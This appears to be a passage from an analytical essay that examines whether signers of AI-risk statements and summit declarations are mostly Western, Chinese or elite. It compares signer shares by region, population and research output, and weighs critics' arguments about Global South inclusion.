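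Four of the mixed coalition's Northern and international members, Access Now, ARTICLE 19, APC and the Global Network Initiative, are also missing from the organizations on the Global Call. The gap may therefore reflect the separation between digital rights groups and AI safety groups as much as the one between North and South. There are exceptions, such as the head of Reporters Without Borders, who signed the call. But the organizers of the Global Call came from the AI safety world and mostly recruited through people they knew, so they would tend to miss a digital rights group in London as well as one in Kampala.

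If the Alliance's other 25 members had signed the Global Call, about a third of the organizations on it would be from the Global South, instead of 16%. Nobody knows how many would have agreed, and some might have insisted on different wording, but Paradigm Initiative could have put the organizers in touch with all of them.

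## Do the counts support the charge of a Western and Chinese elite project?

The lists can be compared only roughly, because some contain people, others contain organizations or states, and the two mass petitions have no country data. The table treats the scientists' dialogues as one group of 58 people, because many of those people signed several of the first four statements. The table's headline names are the first 50 on the 2023 statement, the 65 on the Global Call's front page and the best-known signers of the two petitions.

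| Statement | Signers | Global South | Mainland China | Headline names from the South | Headline names from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | 689 people | 4% | 1% | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Scientists' dialogues, 2023–2025 | 58 people | 0 | 43% | – | – |
| Global Call, individuals | 744 people | 7–11% | 2% | 6 or 7 of 65 | 4 of 65 |
| Global Call, organizations | 100 organizations | 16–17% | 4% | – | – |
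| Pause letter, 2023 | 31,810 people | Unknown | Unknown | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | 134,015 people | Unknown | Unknown | 0 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 states, plus New Zealand from 2024 | 28% | Signed | – | – |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 states | 30% | Did not sign | – | – |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 states | 26–28% | Signed | – | – |
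| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 states | 40–46% | Signed | – | – |

The share of signers from the Global South is lowest where organizers sought AI researchers and highest where they sought institutions. It is zero in the scientists' dialogues, a sixth among organizations on the Global Call, and at least two-fifths among governments in New Delhi. Because the shares differ this much, no single verdict on the charge is accurate for every statement.

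The charge also combines four claims that could be true or false separately: that most signers are Western, that China is the main non-Western presence, that the signers are an elite, and that Western organizations control the texts.

### Where the charge comes from

Critics called the 2023 signers an elite on the day the list came out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan called it an "AI power list" in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the company heads on it were best placed to use AI to accumulate power and wealth, and that rules against future rogue AI would entrench them further. The philosopher Émile Torres wrote that extinction "would directly affect the elite, which is why they care about mitigating risks", in a post that HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) reproduces in edited form. The Decoder, a technology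 news site, described the signers as an "AI elite".

Three weeks earlier, a group of women and non-binary technology experts with roots outside the white West had made a similar complaint about the press. Their *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (Free Press, 2023) said that "tech CEOs and their public relations departments" had long defined media coverage of technology's risks.

Other critics object to the debate's narrow geography. Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at Brookings, which held a webinar on the subject (Brookings, 2025), said that AI safety narratives "often prioritize Western perspectives". Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher who works with a Chilean research group, complained that the Bletchley summit would appeal only to a narrow set of countries. An opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) criticized "a small group of wealthy technological powers and large corporations"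 for dominating the debate on AI governance. None of these criticisms was about a list of signatures, so applying them to one requires further argument.

None of the critics describes the signers as a joint Western and Chinese elite either. Lehuedé contrasts China favorably with Britain, because China was courting developing countries through the BRICS group and its own governance initiative while Britain invited only a few of them. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* treats the same outreach as a threat and warns that China could fill the gap if Western countries leave the South out. The closest criticism is the Southern coalitions' complaint about "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations", which is about who dominates AI rather than who signs letters about it.

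### Are most signers Western?

The counts support the charge on nearly every list of individuals with enough data to check. North America and Europe account for 89% of the names on the 2023 statement, 80% of the Global Call's headline signers and 82% of its other initial signers. All 40 of the famous signers counted for the pause letter are based in North America, Europe or Israel.

Western signers were a majority at three of the four scientists' meetings with full lists of signers, though only narrowly in Shanghai (17 of 32). The exception was the Beijing meeting, where 13 of the 24 signers worked in China.

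Reclassifying the doubtful countries doesn't change this. Even if China and every borderline place count as part of the Global South, the South has 7.5% of the 2023 list. Counting by birthplace could change the share more, since many people at American universities and companies grew up elsewhere. But 111 more of the 689 signers would have to come from the Global South for its share to reach a fifth, and nobody has established where enough of them come from to tell how close the list is to that share.

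The charge does not hold for governments. Western states, loosely defined to include Japan and Australia, made up about half of the signers at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and about two-thirds in Paris.

### Is China the main non-Western presence?

The Global South has more signers than China on both long lists, with 27 to China's eight on the 2023 statement and at least 53 to China's 13 or 14 on the Global Call. Among organizations on the Global Call, those from the Global South outnumber those from China four to one.

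This compares one country with more than a hundred, so China could still be the largest single non-Western source of names. China is the largest on the 2023 statement, but with only one more signer than Brazil. On the Global Call, Turkey has between 16 and 21 signers, more than China, although the Turkish signers are all far down the list.

China stands out at the top of the 2023 statement, among the best-known signers of the superintelligence statement, and in the scientists' dialogues. Nobody from the South appears in any of these three groups. "Western and Chinese" is therefore an accurate description of the dialogues, whose organizers use it themselves, but a misleading one of the two long lists of signers.

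### Are the signers an elite?

The organizers of most of these lists would presumably agree that their signers are an elite. They wanted prominent people in order to attract attention. The Center for AI Safety has only two categories for its signers, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures".

The signers at the top of the list have closer ties to the AI industry than the rest. On the Center for AI Safety page from January 2026, 20 of the first 50 signers list a job at a company that develops AI. Twelve of those 20 are at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. These three companies account for 24% of the first 50 signers, compared with 15% of the full list. But the industry's elite was divided, since Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

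Some critics care more about the signers' interests than their rank. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on how to evaluate AI, cites Meredith Whittaker's point that some leading signers ran the companies and could have stopped the work themselves, and Joanna Bryson's description of the 2023 statement as "openly regulatory interference". Counting signers by country doesn't answer either objection, since both would apply equally to a list with twice as many Brazilians and the same company heads.

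The signers from the Global South include former presidents, a supreme court judge and the founder of a large tutoring company, so recruiting more people like them would make a list less Western but not much less elite. The clearest exceptions to the charge are the later signers of the Global Call, who include students and schoolteachers, and probably most signers of the two petitions.

Torres also claimed in the HOLO post that risks that harm marginalized people without killing everyone "don't get signatures like this". Two years later, the Global Call warned of disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations, and it drew support from Nobel laureates and former presidents. But it also warned of engineered pandemics and loss of control, so that support doesn't clearly refute the claim. The joint statement by the two Southern coalitions left out those two dangers and has no comparable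 list of famous supporters.

### Do Western organizations control the texts?

Testing this charge requires evidence about who drafted the texts, which signer counts can't provide. Three people in Paris could write a text that has signers in every country.

American nonprofits wrote the 2023 statement and both petitions. Segerie, in Paris, wrote the first drafts of the Global Call, and most of the people who commented on them were in Europe or the United States. The claim is true of these four documents but not of the scientists' dialogues, which Chinese and Western scientists founded together and Chinese institutions have twice hosted. Britain, South Korea, France and India each hosted one of the summits, and governments negotiated over at least some of the drafts. Southern coalitions wrote their own proposals to the UN.

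Whoever drafts a text decides which dangers it covers, and signers usually can't change it. This supports the complaint about Western dominance more strongly than any percentage of signers, because better recruiting after the drafting would not have fixed the problem. Someone from the Global Digital Justice Forum could have signed the Global Call but couldn't have added a demand for a treaty on corporate liability.

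### A petition with signers in 184 countries

Scientists have written warnings with a wider reach. In *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017) described how deforestation, climate change and species loss had worsened since a similar warning in 1992. BioScience published it with 15,364 signers from 184 countries. Five weeks later, the University of Gothenburg's *Close to 20,000 scientists now signed the second warning to humanity* (2017) reported 19,462 signatures.

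The 1992 version was closer to the AI statements, with about 1,700 signers, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences. The 2017 version had nine times as many signers, which suggests that a much larger group of scientists can later sign a warning that started with an elite.

Three of the eight authors worked in the Global South: Mauro Galetti in Brazil, Mohammed Alamgir in Bangladesh and Mahmoud Mahmoud in Nigeria. The article was also available in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Neither the 2023 AI statement nor the Global Call had a comparable share of drafters working in the Global South.

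The number of countries is less informative than it looks. Ripple and colleagues give no regional shares in the article, and their total of 15,364 signers from 184 countries could consist of 15,181 Americans and one scientist from each of the other 183 countries. The real distribution was surely less extreme, but finding it would require going through the names in the article's supplement. Longer lists also tend to include more countries. The 2023 AI statement had signers from about 40 countries a day after its launch, when it had roughly 376 names, about a fortieth as many as the environmental warning.

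The earlier effort also benefited from its subject, because ecologists work wherever there are forests and fisheries, while AI research needs expensive computers and is concentrated in fewer places. Still, the organizers of AI statements could have learned from that effort, and they had a contact in William Ripple, one of the 689 signers of the 2023 statement.

### Population and expertise as yardsticks

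A representation ratio is a region's share of signers divided by its share of a comparison group, so 1 means proportional. World population is the easy choice of comparison group. China has about 17.5% of the world's people, and Africa and Latin America together have about 27%.

For AI researchers, Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts authorships at one of the field's main conferences. China leads with 12,046, followed by the United States with 9,058 and South Korea with 1,120. China has 46% of the total for the top eight countries. Its share of all authorships must be somewhat lower, so its true ratios are slightly higher than those below. (An author with three papers counts three times.)

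No country in the Global South is in the top eight, so the South needs a different comparison. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or published at least three substantial works on it. Of the 211 whose region the study reports, three were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two were in Africa, or 2.4% in total. The table leaves out India and its neighbors because the study puts all of Asia in one group.

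| Signers | China, by population | China, by NeurIPS authorships | Africa and Latin America, by population | Africa and Latin America, by AI risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement, full list | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2023 statement, first 50 names | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scientists' dialogues | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Global Call, all individuals | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

Africa and Latin America have about a tenth of the signers on the 2023 statement that they would have if signers were distributed by population. Because hardly any of the recognized experts work there, the regions' share of signers is still slightly higher than their share of experts, and on the Global Call it is twice as high.

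China, by contrast, looks even less well represented on the long lists when compared by share of researchers instead of population, because it produces so much of the research. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had only recently overtaken every other region at NeurIPS, so using 2023 research data would make its underrepresentation on the 2023 statement look a little smaller. In the scientists' dialogues, China's representation is two and a half times its share of population but almost exactly matches its share of research.

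The dialogues' empty cells for Africa and Latin America call for some caution. A random draw of 58 people from the world's population would include about 16 from those two regions, while a random draw from the surveyed experts would include one or two on average and could easily include none.

The expert comparison is fragile because it rests on five people. Three more respondents from Africa would cut the ratio for the 2023 statement from 1.1 to 0.7. But older conference data support the same conclusion. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and groups the institutions by national income. Low- and lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Nigeria, had about 1% of the papers at ICML, another major AI conference, in 2017 and 2018. They have 11 signers on the 2023 statement,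 or 1.6%.

A more serious problem is that the comparison group may have the same gaps as the lists. Researchers who recruit AI risk experts probably use many of the same contacts as people who collect signatures. If so, a ratio near 1 would show only that the organizers did no worse than the rest of their field.

Many critics wanted the statements to cover present-day harms, so research on those harms is a useful comparison. It is also spread very unequally across countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors in the United States who write about bias in AI, 241 in China and 64 in India. A statement about bias would probably have had mostly Western signers too. But Americans outnumber Indians by 18 to 1 in that field and by 116 to 1 on the 2023 statement, so its organizers missed many Indian researchers who were already studying how AI can harm people.

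The scientists' dialogues present the views of experts, so it is fairer to compare their signers with the distribution of research output. The Global Call for AI Red Lines refers to "universally unacceptable risks", and the Future of Life Institute claimed a "growing global consensus" for its superintelligence statement. Both claims are about humanity, so their signers should be compared with the distribution of the world's population. The Global Call's signers match it poorly, and nobody can make that comparison for the superintelligence statement.

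A low ratio doesn't mean that people in countries with few or no signers are unconcerned about AI. The Carnegie Endowment cites a 2021 Lloyd's Register Foundation poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. Distrust of AI is not the same as fear of extinction, but the poll suggests that where signers come from is a poor guide to where the public is concerned.

### Presence on a list and influence over the rules

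Even if the organizers had found enough Southern signers to make every ratio equal to 1, that would not satisfy Cai and Guan (2026). In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, they argue that getting developing countries to sign a declaration is easier than achieving what they call structural inclusion. A country has structural inclusion when it can evaluate AI models, regulate what its government buys, build its own datasets and get access to computing power.

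Africa has about 260 data centers, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. American companies received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025. A government that rents both its AI models and its computers from abroad has little leverage over a supplier that crosses a red line, whatever statements that government has signed.

Cai and Guan also observe that Southern countries have the most say in forums with high legitimacy but little binding force, such as the UN General Assembly, and the least in technical standards bodies and export control arrangements, where decisions have more practical effect. The summits fit this pattern. The South's share of signers was highest in New Delhi, where the text was voluntary, and no Southern country belonged to the small group that discussed safety testing with AI companies at Bletchley.

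The report has a political slant. It was presented at China's main AI conference, praises China's governance initiative, and emphasizes building capacity, as Chinese diplomacy does. But it also places China beside the United States and the EU as a power whose rules others must adapt to, and leaves China out of its classification of Southern countries. That is closer to the critics' view of China than to the Chinese government's description of the country as part of the Global South.

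Orembo (2026) makes a related argument from Nairobi in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Most safety testing checks for dangerous abilities in the model, such as deception or help with biological weapons. Many of the harms Orembo sees in Africa appear only after deployment, when a credit-scoring system excludes informal workers or a medical translation tool confuses antibiotics with insecticides. A model could pass every test in London and still cause such harms in a language nobody tested.

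Orembo argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence, perhaps a regional safety institute under the African Union, and not simply "a seat at existing safety tables". Costa Rica's science minister made much the same point at the UN dialogue in Geneva, saying that concentrated infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about risk.

These arguments weaken the organizers' case and part of the critics' case. If signatures don't give a country influence, a long list of Southern signers is poor evidence of inclusion, and a short list does those countries little harm. But a few signatures sometimes do bring influence. Those of senior Chinese researchers may have given AI safety more weight in Beijing, and the signature of a respected scientist in Brasília or Abuja might have had a similar effect there.

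### Does it matter who signs?

Signers can reply that they claim to know something about a danger and never claimed to represent anyone. If every seismologist who warned of an earthquake lived in Japan, the people at risk would still be wise to listen.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, who signed both the 2023 statement and the Global Call, supports this reply. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Experts therefore need to show only that the chance of AI killing everyone is too large to dismiss, not that it is probable, and a fairly small group could show this. Price also sees a useful role for authoritative scientific voices, such as national academies, when public debate gets noisy.

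The reply works well for the scientists' dialogues, at least where they describe dangers, but it covers only half of the 2023 sentence. AI researchers have some expertise on the factual question of whether AI could cause extinction. But calling its prevention a "global priority" is a judgment about what matters most, and technical expertise doesn't qualify anyone to tell Malawi how to rank that risk against malaria. Lazar and colleagues criticized this part of the sentence, arguing that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. Their argument depended partly on their view in 2023 that runaway AI was some way off, so it gets weaker as AI improves.

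The reply does not cover the Global Call's demand for a treaty, which would bind people who had no part in writing it. It applies even less to the petitions, which depend on the number of people behind them for their force. The evidence of wider public support is also mostly American. *Measuring the Machine* mentions a survey of 2,407 people in the United States, 59% of whom supported the pause letter.

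Another reply is that a statement's truth doesn't depend on who signs it. This is true of every factual claim in these texts, including the Global Call's warning that human control over AI will become harder to maintain. It doesn't apply to requests, such as a proposal for a treaty, which can be wise or fair but not true or false.

It is also an odd defense of a list of signatures. Organizers collect names because most readers can't judge the arguments themselves and treat expert agreement as evidence. That evidence is stronger when the experts reached their views independently. About 63 signers of the 2023 statement worked at Google DeepMind. They had read the same papers and talked to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 63 scientists scattered across 30 countries would be.

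Where experts come from can also affect what they know. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that the severity of a threat depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is, and that standard accounts of existential risk from AI neglect the inequality in both between North and South. A panel with nobody from the most exposed countries might understand what a model can do but misjudge how much damage would follow. Despite the emphasis on scientific authority, Price recommends a community that is "inclusive on many dimensions" for dealing with AI's risks.

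Neither reply helps governments much. They sign on behalf of their populations, so when a state doesn't sign, its population hasn't consented, however good the science behind the text. The objection about influence is more pressing for governments, because they can consent to a declaration without having had any say in its contents.
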